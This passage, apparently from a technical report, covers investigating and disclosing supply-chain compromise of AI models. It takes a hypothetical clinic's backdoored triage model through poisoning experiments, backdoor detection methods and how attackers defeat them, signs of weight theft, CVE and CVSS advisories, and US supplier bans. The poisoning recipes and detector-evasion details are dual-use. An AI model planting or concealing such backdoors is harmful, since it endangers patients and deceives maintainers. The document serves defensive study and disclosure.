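Choosing which repositories to scan would raise the share of correct flags more than lowering the false-alarm rate would. With DITTO's rates, the registry would get 1,000 correct flags and 6,993 false ones, so 12.5% would be correct. If the scanner instead checked a group in which 1% of repositories were malicious, perhaps those from new accounts with names similar to famous companies' names, about 48% of its flags would be correct.

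A second scanner with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags from 8% to 89%, but only if the two made mistakes independently. Real scanners often make the same mistakes. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling each flagged all 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", so using all three gave no more information about those files than using one. A reviewer learns more from a different kind of check, such as loading the file on an isolated machine and recording what it does. Qin and colleagues did this with a sentiment model that an earlier research collection had listed as malicious, and found it was harmless.

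### Confirming a backdoor when the trigger is known

A poisoned model can pass all of these scans, even when stored in the safest file format, because the attacker changed what the model learned without adding code. An investigator has to show that a particular input changes the model's behaviour, and preferably that the planted data caused the change.

The poisoning experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute is a good model for such a test. Souly and colleagues made each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and between 400 and 900 randomly chosen tokens of gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, three for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of clean text and number of poisoned documents. They gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of the continuations,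 which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. For every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to cause this, and they raised perplexity by more than 200.

For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, so a tiny planted share is not a reason for a maintainer to dismiss a report. The number of planted documents needed was also nearly constant in fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers could reach only through OpenAI's online service. Customers of such a service can't examine the weights, but they can still compare the model's responses with and without a trigger.

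However, the investigator needs the right trigger. In Souly and colleagues' later tests, phrases that looked similar to the trigger rarely set off the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that fragments of a trigger often do work, and that in some models a single token from it is enough. Both results can be true because a phrase that looks similar may contain none of the important fragments. Someone who tests a rough guess at the trigger and sees no effect should report the guess and shouldn't call the model clean.

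The clinic is in a better position. Even if the maintainer's warning gives only the hashes of the planted records, the clinic can find those records in its own copy and read the phrase that all 250 share. It can then write 100 invented emergency messages and run them through two models: Message sorter 1.0, and a new one that it has fine-tuned in the same way without the planted records. Suppose it gets these results:

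| Emergency messages rated urgent, out of 100 | As written | With the odd phrase | With an unrelated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message sorter 1.0 | 96 | 7 | 95 |
| New model, without the 250 records | 96 | 96 | 95 |

The test with an unrelated phrase rules out that any extra words would confuse the model. The behaviour also disappears in the new model, which was trained without the suspect records. Together, these results are strong evidence of a working backdoor, though they don't establish who planted the records or why.

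### Searching for a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

Without a warning, the clinic might look for phrases that always appear with the same rating. It would find the planted phrase, but probably also "repeat prescription", which may never have appeared in an urgent message. A model can learn to rely too much on that phrase even if nobody has attacked it.

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community, encountered "natural" trojans in TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors that began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for weaknesses that a model develops by itself, for instance by associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a weakness, so it is worth fixing, but it isn't evidence of tampering.

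TrojAI's teams used two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the teams had other models to compare them with, but it was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computation and was arguably the most successful method, especially as the models grew. The report still treats large language models as an unsolved problem, because they accept too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

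*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. The instruction "Respond Spanish:" also changes a model's behaviour whenever it appears, so a search for anything that acts like a trigger would produce many false alarms. This is a good argument against expecting one detector to find everything, but it is too pessimistic about simple backdoors, as Microsoft's scanner shows. The scanner assumes nothing about the trigger or the attacker's aim and works in four steps:

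1. It prompts the model with special markers from its chat template. A poisoned model often responds with fragments of the data used to poison it, because it has memorised them.
2. It picks out suspicious strings from these fragments.
3. It tests whether each string draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much more predictable.
4. It ranks the strings as possible triggers.

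The first step builds on earlier work on extracting training data from language models, according to *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner. Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with no false alarms, according to Khilar's summary in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026).

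That is the best of these results on models of practical size, but the researchers had made the poisoned models themselves. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. When the trigger instead made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scanner also needs the weights, so it can't check a model that is available only through an online service.

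Triggers that depend on meaning are harder still to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. This experiment tested the assumption that a poisoned model will leak its trigger, but it used one model and one sampling setting and did not test the complete scanner. Still, it suggests that the scanner may find little evidence of a trigger that has no fixed wording.

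Khilar's own method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. Call this score s. Every fine-tuning changes some tokens' scores a lot, so the method compares s with the same token's scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

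z = (s − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

The method flags the token with the highest z as a suspected part of the trigger. In one example, where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty for high scores to the poisoned training, the method failed on all eight models, and the backdoors worked every time. Differences in training settings can also cause false alarms. An earlier form of the score flagged two of six clean models, but correcting for the overall size of the changes eliminated these false alarms. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the clinic's 7-billion-parameter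 model.

The method also can't repair a model. When Khilar restored all the weights it had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Reese and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure that nothing remains. A positive result from any of these detectors gives an investigator a phrase that still has to be tested as described above. A negative result is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

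### Evidence that someone has stolen the weights

Theft leaves the owner's files unchanged, so the owner can't discover it by scanning or testing the model. The evidence is mostly in logs. Suppose the developer of the clinic's base model had kept it private. Good logs would show which account read the four files, when, and from which machine. They would also show how much data left the network afterwards. Sending 14 gigabytes at 100 megabits a second takes about 19 minutes. A transfer of that size to an unfamiliar address, just after somebody read the files, would be strong evidence of copying.

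Most cases will be less clear. The developer's own servers may fetch all 14 gigabytes whenever they start, so large transfers are routine. An intruder with an employee's password looks like the employee in the log, and could copy out a gigabyte of the weights a day for two weeks without causing an unusual peak. If the traffic is encrypted, the log shows its volume but not its content. An intruder who controls the machine may also delete log entries, so the developer should send a copy of every log to a separate system where nobody can change it.

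A report of theft has to separate three claims: that an intruder could have reached the weights, that somebody read them, and that a copy left the network. Investigators can often confirm the first but not the third. A log that shows no theft is weak evidence that none occurred unless it covers every route to the weights, including backups and the cloud provider's staff. For example, Lin and colleagues' attack read weights directly from an accelerator's memory, which a log of file access wouldn't record.

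Owners may also suspect theft because somebody else's model behaves like theirs, but this is weak evidence. Two models can behave similarly because their developers trained on much of the same public text or started from the same open model. A competitor may also have trained on answers collected from the owner's public service, which could break the terms of use but doesn't require access to the weights. A model may name the wrong company as its maker because its training data included conversations with that company's chatbot.

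Comparing the weights gives much stronger evidence. Separate training runs don't produce the same billions of numbers, so a matching hash, or close agreement across most of the weights, shows that one file came from the other or that both had the same parent. But a thief will probably keep the file private and let outsiders see only the model's answers. A developer can prepare for this by training the model to give a secret response to a secret phrase, which serves as a fingerprint. This is technically a backdoor, and Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss triggers of this kind. If the developer has kept both the phrase and the response secret, and a stranger's model gives the right response, that model very probably derives from the developer's. The developer still can't tell whether the copy came from an intruder, an employee or a customer with a licence.

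### What a report should contain

Many reports don't give the recipient enough information to check them. Qin and colleagues point out that PickleScan and ModelScan warn of a dangerous import without showing how the file uses it, so the recipient has to repeat the whole analysis. A good report identifies the exact files by hash, explains how to reproduce the result, and lists what nobody has checked. It also gives a level of confidence for each claim, since the reporter may be certain about the files but unsure about the motive.

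The clinic could send this report to the dataset's maintainer after its tests:

| Part of the report | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Affected files | Revision 14 of the dataset and Message sorter 1.0, with a SHA-256 hash of each |
| Finding | 250 records contain the same odd phrase, and all are rated "not urgent" |
| How to find the records | A SHA-256 hash of each record, with the exact treatment of spaces and line breaks |
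| How to reproduce the behaviour | The base model's revision and four file hashes, the training settings and software versions, and the 100 invented messages |
| Result | With the phrase, the model rated 7 of 100 emergencies urgent, against 96 without it; a model trained without the records rated 96 urgent either way |
| Confidence that revision 14 contains the records | Certain, because the hashes match |
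| Confidence that the records caused the behaviour | High, from one retrained model |
| Confidence that somebody planted them deliberately | Moderate; a faulty import could also have repeated a phrase and damaged the ratings |
| Not checked | Other revisions, other base models, other possible triggers, and the base model's own training data |
| Contact | The clinic's IT department, with the date of the finding and a list of who already knows |

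The maintainer can hash its own copy of revision 14 and confirm within minutes that the records are in it. Confirming the behaviour takes a fine-tuning run. The maintainer may not be able to afford one, but another user of the dataset could do it from the same report. The clinic wrote the messages itself so that it could share them without revealing anything about a patient.

If the phrase had made no difference, the clinic should still have sent the report. Even if the model had rated all 100 emergencies urgent with the phrase included, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, and a model trained from a different base might have learned the backdoor. The accurate finding would then be "planted records present, no effect found in 100 messages", and other users would still need to remove the records.

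## Naming and classifying a compromised component

The dataset's maintainer now has to turn the clinic's report into a warning that strangers can act on. Its readers need to recognise the component in their own records, understand what kind of fault it has and judge how quickly to respond. Software security has standard tools for all three tasks, but they only partly fit AI components.

### Names, revisions and hashes

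People usually refer to a model by its repository name, which may now belong to a different owner. Names are also unreliable for finding projects that use a compromised model. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for the exact names of flagged models, a method that misses any project that loads a renamed copy.

A package URL gives more detail in a fixed order. Ecma International's *Package-URL (PURL) specification* (2025) made the format a formal standard. One of its examples, `pkg:deb/debian/curl@7.50.3-1?arch=i386&distro=jessie`, gives the package type, publisher, program and version, followed by optional details. Hugging Face models have their own package type, which uses a commit hash as the version. The version-control system computes this long number from the repository's contents and history.

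Commits are safer than tags or branch names, which an owner can move to different files. Loading software often accepts any of the three. For example, the revision setting in modosaic's *hf_model_spec* takes a revision, a tag or a commit. People can also leave the version out. Under PURL's rules for Conan, a package manager, an address without a recipe revision refers to the latest one available, so what the address refers to can change over time.

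Package URLs have two further gaps for AI. A single Hugging Face repository may hold the same model in several file formats, and users have complained that package URLs can't be used to distinguish them. This matters when the pickle version is dangerous and the Safetensors version is harmless. The second gap is that the Hugging Face type is for models, so the maintainer of a dataset has to identify it by a web address and a commit instead.

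Hashes avoid these problems, and Radanliev and colleagues refer to each model file in their records by its SHA-256 hash. However, a hash matches only exact copies of the file.

| Identifier | Reliable after the repository changes hands? | Finds a copy on another site? | Finds a converted copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository name | No | Only if the copy kept the name | Only if the copy kept the name |
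| Tag or branch | No | No | No |
| Commit, alone or in a package URL | Yes | Only if someone copied the repository's history too | No |
| File hash | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these reliably finds a converted copy. The warning has to list the hashes of known conversions separately, and owners of unlisted conversions have to know which original their copy came from.

A model available only through an online service has no public files to hash. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name or leave further details to free text. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through the website, the programming interface or another company's product. The date of use would also help.

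### What can get a CVE number

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which include software suppliers, research groups and national response teams, assign CVE numbers to flaws. The current rules are in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August. A CNA first decides whether there is a vulnerability, meaning either a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or conditions that allow a breach of a security policy.

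The rules contain no list of AI cases, but they lead to fairly clear answers for most of them:

| Case | Likely answer | Rule that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in a library that loads weight files | Yes | It is an ordinary software vulnerability |
| Malware that somebody uploads as a new model | Probably no | A CNA must not count general-purpose malicious code |
| A known model that somebody alters to add a backdoor | Possibly | A CNA may count a product that someone has modified to become malicious |
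| A poisoned dataset | Unclear | The same rule, if the CNA accepts that a dataset is a product |
| Offensive or false answers | No | There is no effect on security |
| A trick that gets a file past a scanner | Usually no | Detection is imperfect anyway, unless the scanner has a specific flaw |

CNAs can't refuse a number solely because a case involves AI. If a CNA makes a reasonable effort and still can't decide, it should assign a number so that people can discuss the problem. These rules give the dataset's maintainer a good argument for getting one. The clinic couldn't get a number for Message sorter 1.0, because CNAs should not number vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available.

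The CNA whose scope fits best has the first chance to assign a number. If the problem is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme decides whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, directs another CNA to number it. A small dataset project is unlikely to be a CNA, so its maintainer would probably have to ask one with a broader scope.

Deciding how many numbers a poisoned dataset should have is harder. Products that share vulnerable code must share one number, while flaws that can be fixed independently should have separate ones. Twenty models trained on revision 14 share no code with the dataset, and each owner has to retrain separately, so these rules would probably require twenty numbers. But one number for the dataset would be much more useful, because a single search could then find all twenty models.

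### Whether to extend CVE or build something separate

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE identifiers to models. It compares a model to a database. If an attacker extracts secrets by sending clever queries through a badly written website, the fault is in the website, because the database is working as designed. Similarly, if an application lets anyone send unlimited queries to a model and someone copies the model's behaviour or recovers its training data, the application is responsible.

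NVIDIA proposes two tests for giving a model its own number. The model must have failed at its intended job in a way that breaches security, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for a number to help users find and fix it. Most attacks fail the second test because they work on nearly every model, so a number for "this model can be tricked by unusual prompts" would have to be given to all of them.

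This argument is convincing for behaviour that models have in common, but less so for bad files. NVIDIA argues that malicious code in a pickle file is a problem with the loading software, since converting the file or changing the software removes the risk. But someone who still has the file needs a way to identify it. NVIDIA also leaves tampered weights and poisoned datasets mostly to supply-chain checks, but revision 14 passed every signature check.

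NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate poisoning that puts a reproducible backdoor into particular weights. It concedes that such a model may deserve a CVE number because people can track the poisoned weights as a distinct object. Revision 14 also fits this description. It is one fixed file, and a CVE number would help users find and replace it.

The CVE programme's working group on AI has leaned towards NVIDIA's general position. According to the CVE Board (2025) minutes for 1 October, the group had drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, mainly about unsafe loading of models and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads). The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications. The board was still discussing whether to publish the draft as a white paper or a blog post.

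Flaws in AI applications already receive CVE numbers. For example, CVE-2026-78379, which appears in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, is a flaw in an Amazon package of tools for AI agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves code before it runs. Upgrading to version 0.8.5 fixes the flaw. A poisoned dataset is rarely so easy to fix, because removing the poisoned records from the next revision does not change the models already trained on them.

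The main argument for a separate system is that a CVE record assumes a product with a defect and a supplier who can fix it. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* points out that the same prompt can produce different answers, and that the cause may lie in the weights, the dataset, the documents the model consults or the hosting settings. Zafran sells security software, so it has an interest in problems that CVE scanners miss. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposed a separate AI vulnerability database that would draw on each model's bill of materials. Such a database could have fields for training data and triggers, which CVE lacks.

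A separate database also needs people to add entries and search them. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which volunteers can contribute to, had 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. Protect AI's scanning database had nearly 17,000 flagged models. The two databases count different things, and many of the flags may be wrong, but AVID covers only a small part of what people find.

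It would therefore make sense to give altered files CVE numbers, since hospitals and scanner vendors already search by them, and to record general model behaviour in a system with more suitable fields. This would need no new rule for altered models, only clearer guidance on datasets. It would add to the work of the CVE Program, which is already preparing for large numbers of ordinary software flaws discovered by AI. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is aimed at AI companies that find such flaws, not at faults in their models.

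### What each scheme classifies

A number identifies a problem but not its type. Several schemes indicate the type, but they classify different things, so one case can have an entry in each without contradiction.

| Scheme | What it classifies | The clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | Weaknesses, or types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities | No close match; "embedded malicious code" is near, but the records contain no code |
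| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques that attackers use against AI | Poisoning training data |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities in AI models, datasets and systems, by their effect | A security problem in a dataset |
| Incident databases | Events in the world, usually with harm | Nothing to record as harm unless a patient suffered a delay |

CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is the oldest and mainly helps developers, who can look for a type of mistake before release. Its entry for unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding objects from untrusted data, fits pickle files well. Its AI entries are newer. Version 4.15 added one for failing to check a generative model's output, according to PointGuard AI's *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework*, and version 4.16 added one for prompt injection, according to the history in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*.

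MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs both CWE and ATLAS. An ATLAS entry for poisoning describes how an attacker works, but two otherwise unrelated poisoned datasets would have the same entry. AVID separates a vulnerability from the reports about it, so the database would list revision 14 once even if several users reported it. AVID focuses on problems that arise during development, so it suits poisoned data better than deployment faults.

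The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor collect events. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a hazard as conditions that may lead to one. Revision 14 was a hazard from the day somebody planted the records. If a patient waited six hours because the model rated her message "not urgent", that would be an incident, and the databases would file it by the harm she suffered. A search for the dataset might not find the incident, because the clinic's staff may not have known the cause when they reported the delay.

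Longpre and colleagues found that these schemes don't translate easily into one another. Their own form, FLARE-AI, accepts every kind of flaw and starts with three questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit. The answers determine which questions follow, and the form produces a machine-readable record. The researchers defer work on flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, such as the one in the clinic's case.

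Even counting the AI entries in CVE takes special effort. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) uses a system of several AI agents to sort entries from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and attacks on models.

### Scoring one unsafe file

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Under version 3.0, a score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 or more critical, as *ReVul-CoT* (2025) lists them, and version 3.1 keeps the same bands. The scorer answers eight questions. The first four ask how an attacker gets in, and the last three ask how much harm follows for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The remaining one, scope, asks whether the damage spreads beyond the component that has the flaw. If it doesn't, version 3.1 uses these formulas:

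impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

Take a pickle file that runs an attacker's commands when it loads. Strictly, the score belongs to the software that lets this happen, but the file is what people will ask about. The result depends on who loads it:

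| Input | An employee downloads and opens it | A server fetches and loads it automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local, 0.55 | Network, 0.85 |
| Complexity | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| Action by a user | Required, 0.62 | None, 0.85 |
| C, I and A | High, 0.56 each | High, 0.56 each |
| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Exploitability | 1.83 | 3.89 |
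| Score | 7.8, high | 9.8, critical |

The first case counts as local because the commands run only when somebody opens the file on their own machine. Both scores are reasonable, and an administrator who saw either one would know to act soon. CVSS works here because the harm is of the usual kind, in which the attacker can read, change and delete whatever the program can.

### Why a backdoor has no clear score

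For the backdoor in the clinic's model, a scorer has to choose between two moments. The attacker planted the records months ago, but the damage occurs when a message with the odd phrase arrives. CVSS has no rule for attacks that pass through somebody else's training run, so two careful people could fill in the form like this:

| Input | Mild reading | Severe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
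| Complexity | High, because someone must first train on the data | Low, because the phrase then works nearly every time |
| Privileges | Low, for an account that can add records | None, because anyone can send the clinic a message |
| Action by a user | Required, because the clinic chose the dataset | None, because staff do nothing when the message arrives |
| Scope | Unchanged | Changed, because bad data harms a separate system |
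| Confidentiality | None | None |
| Integrity | Low, because one rating is wrong | High, because the wrong rating can hide an emergency |
| Availability | None | None |
| Score | 2.6, low | 8.6, high |

Scope and integrity are the hardest to score. Scope depends on whether the dataset and the model count as one component. Integrity usually concerns altered data, but nobody altered anything on the clinic's server, and the model gave the wrong answer. Neither score reflects how many patients use the service or how long they wait, which matters most to the clinic. Version 4.0 lets a supplier add a note about risks to human safety, but the note doesn't change the base score.

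*SkillVetBench* (2026) suggests that low scores for such problems are common. It examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. Skills with supply-chain problems had an average CVSS 4.0 score of 2.30, against 4.16 for those that let an attacker inject commands, yet a language model flagged the skills with supply-chain problems as suspicious. The paper concludes that CVSS can't account for dependencies that a skill fetches only when it runs. That is plausible, but the evidence is a disagreement between the CVSS formula and a language model that may flag too many skills.

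Some researchers still use CVSS, borrowing scores from similar flaws. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) considers a language model that gives clinical recommendations. It divides an attack on the model into branches, one of which is tampering with the model, and approximates the risk of each path with published CVEs. For prompt injection, it uses one CVE for instructions the attacker types and another for instructions hidden in other material. This gives analysts a score quickly, but the score was calculated for another product, and few CVEs cover poisoned datasets.

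Others have proposed new scores, such as OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which reached version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It covers AI agents, which can act on their own, and OWASP bases it on the idea that an agent's abilities amplify an existing risk. Its ten core risks include the agent's supply chain. The clinic's model only rates messages, so most of the amplifying factors would add little to its score, however dangerous a wrong rating may be.

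*CORTEX* (2025) covers more, with over 120 AI vulnerabilities in 29 groups. Its supply-chain group includes a backdoored model from Hugging Face and a poisoned upload to a registry. But the catalogue also lists missing log details and models that lose accuracy as the world changes. A single scale seems unlikely to rank all of these usefully.

These scores are still proposals, and an organisation that sorts its alerts by CVSS won't see them. If the maintainer does publish a CVSS score, it should include the answers behind it so the clinic can change the ones that don't fit. A plain statement that the model may rate an emergency "not urgent" would be more useful than a score of either 2.6 or 8.6.

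### Advisories that software can read

Most organisations receive more advisories than anyone can read. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard format that lets software do the first sorting. A CSAF file has three main parts. The first describes the document, including its publisher, version and sharing limits. The second lists the products, identified by package URL or file hash. The third describes each vulnerability, which products have it and what users should do. A publisher can use its own number for the vulnerability, so the maintainer doesn't have to wait for a CVE.

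A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement records whether a known flaw affects a particular product. The supplier marks the product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. If the product includes a faulty library but never calls the faulty part, the supplier can mark the product "not affected" so that customers don't update it needlessly.

The two formats could carry a warning about a model today, but three things are missing. The first is a way to record which data a model's weights were trained on. CSAF 2.0 can express that one product is a component of another or is installed on another, but it has no relationship for "trained on". The AI bill of materials doesn't fill this gap yet. Safronov and colleagues found that SPDX can link a component to a CVE but doesn't relate the CVE to training or to a model's output. They also found that model cards, the descriptive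 pages that developers publish with models, don't include CVEs.

The second is a suitable set of reasons for "not affected". The standard list has five, and three of them concern vulnerable code. A hospital that trained on revision 13 could use "component not present". None of the five fits well for a hospital that trained on revision 14, tested the phrase and saw no effect, because the records were present and a test can't prove that they had no effect on the model. That hospital should choose "under investigation" and describe the test in a note.

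The third is matching warnings to components. Radanliev and colleagues look up CVEs by package URL or by CPE, an older system of product names, so a warning about weights or data with neither identifier won't match anything. They report growing interest in linking AI bills of materials to VEX and CSAF, but their examples are model frameworks, runtime libraries and accelerator software, not datasets or weights.

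The CVE programme is testing something similar to VEX within its own records. In the CVE Board's example, Microsoft adds its products' status to a record about curl, a component that many programs use. The programme planned a formal review of the pilot for August 2026 (*CVE Announce*, 2026). If the pilot became permanent and the poisoned dataset had a CVE number, companies that trained on it could list their models in the same record. Each model could start as "unknown", which the CVE rules already allow for products that may be affected, as long as the CNA determines whether they are within a reasonable time.

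### The advisory for revision 14

The maintainer has confirmed the planted records in its own copy but hasn't trained a model. Its first advisory could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Number 1, version 1, 14 September, signed by the maintainer |
| Component | The dataset's web address, the commit for revision 14, and the file's SHA-256 hash |
| CVE number | Requested; no decision yet |
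| Type | Poisoning of training data (ATLAS) |
| Severity | No CVSS score; an affected model may rate an emergency "not urgent" |
| Known | Revision 14 contains 250 records with the same odd phrase, all rated "not urgent". Revisions 13 and 15 contain none of them |
| Suspected | Training on these records makes a model underrate messages that contain the phrase. One user's model rated 7 of 100 such emergencies urgent, against 96 for a model trained without the records. Somebody probably planted them on purpose |
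| Unknown | Who added the records, whether revision 14 contains others with a different phrase, and whether models built on other base models behave the same way |
| Status | Revision 14: affected. Revision 15: fixed. Revision 13: not affected by these records. Models trained on revision 14: under investigation |
| Not under suspicion | Base models and accelerators, on the evidence so far |
| What to do | Take models trained on revision 14 off urgent messages; fine-tune again from the original base weights, using revision 15 |
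| How to find the records | A separate file of 250 SHA-256 hashes, with the treatment of spaces and line breaks |
| Sharing | TLP:CLEAR, which lets anyone pass the advisory on |
| Next update | 21 September, or earlier if another user repeats the test |

The maintainer lists the effect on models as suspected because only one user has tested it. The clinic has high confidence in its own result and can act on it at once, but the maintainer is warning people who use other base models and training settings. The effect has its own row, so if it turned out to be specific to the clinic's model, the maintainer could correct that row without giving anyone reason to doubt that the 250 records exist.

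CSAF has no separate fields for "known", "suspected" and "unknown", so the maintainer would put those three rows in text notes and the status row in the machine-readable part. A hospital's system could then find revision 14 by its hash and open a task, and the person who takes the task would read the notes. When a second user repeats the clinic's test, the maintainer moves that finding to "known" and issues version 2 under the same advisory number, so the hospital's system updates the existing task instead of opening another.

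## Listing components as untrusted because of their supplier

The maintainer's advisory restricts one revision of one dataset and gives the evidence. Governments also restrict components because of who made them or who could give the maker orders, even when nobody has shown a fault in them. The advisory did not implicate the clinic's base model, but the clinic might still have to remove the model if its developer were on a government list.

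### How the United States excludes a supplier

The main American law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It grew out of a 2017 directive that barred agencies from using products from the security firm Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). The act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, on which twelve agencies and offices sit, including CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency. The council can recommend an exclusion order, which stops agencies from buying a product, or a removal order, which makes them take it off their systems. The rules in eCFR's *General Regulations* (2021), together with Mondaq's account of appeals, give this procedure:

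1. A council member, the head of an agency or anybody else with credible information prompts an evaluation.
2. The council weighs the product's access to data, its security and integrity, any foreign government's influence over the supplier, the laws of the supplier's country, and whether the product sends data abroad.
3. It writes a recommendation, which must include significant contrary evidence and explain why milder measures would not do.
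4. It notifies the supplier, who has 30 days to respond.
5. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.
6. The supplier can appeal to a federal court in Washington within 60 days of learning of the order.

The council can recommend an order without finding a fault, because the rules define supply chain risk as the risk that any person "may" sabotage a product, extract data from it or add unwanted functions. The rules forbid an order based solely on foreign ownership, so the council needs at least one other reason. Officials must review every order at least once a year and can narrow or rescind it. A supplier can also persuade the council to withdraw its recommendation by reducing the risk.

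The right of reply is limited because the government can withhold the information behind a recommendation on national security grounds. The first order under the act, issued in 2025, barred the Swiss company Acronis from intelligence systems without giving reasons. The council may also keep its risk information private, so if it did find a real fault, other users of the product might never hear of it.

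American officials have other ways to restrict a supplier:

| Measure | Who decides | Ground | Supplier's reply | How an entry ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion or removal order | One of three officials, on the council's advice | An assessed supply chain risk | 30 days to respond, then an appeal | Officials rescind it |
| Section 1260H list | The Defense Department | The company counts as a "Chinese military company" and operates in the US | A lawsuit | The department deletes it in an update, at least yearly |
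| Ban on a named model | Congress | A majority vote | Lobbying or a lawsuit | Congress changes the law |

The department's June 2026 update of the Section 1260H list added Baidu and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models (Holland & Knight, 2026). The department had announced an almost identical list in February and then withdrawn it (DLA Piper, 2026). DLA Piper also notes that Section 1260H itself requires only that the list be published. Any penalty comes from other laws. As an example of the third measure, AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* bans the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from intelligence systems, with exceptions for research and national security.

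Diplomacy can delay a listing, so a supplier's absence from a list does not mean the government has cleared it. Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that Washington was delaying the listings to avoid more tension with Beijing.

The label "supply-chain risk" also does not always imply a foreign connection. In February 2026 the Pentagon applied it to Anthropic, an American developer, after a dispute over the safeguards on the company's models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* explains Anthropic's response that the designation could legally cover only the use of its models in defence contracts. Someone who saw only the label could easily have assumed that the models had a technical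 fault.

### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026. It bars civilian agencies from buying the company's products and tells them to remove those they have. The grounds, as CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* and MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* report them, concern several different things:

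| Ground | What it concerns | Does it apply to weights on a US server that sends nothing to DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities can demand data from the company's servers | The online service | No |
| DeepSeek collects account details and may track devices | The online service | No |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | The online service and app | No |
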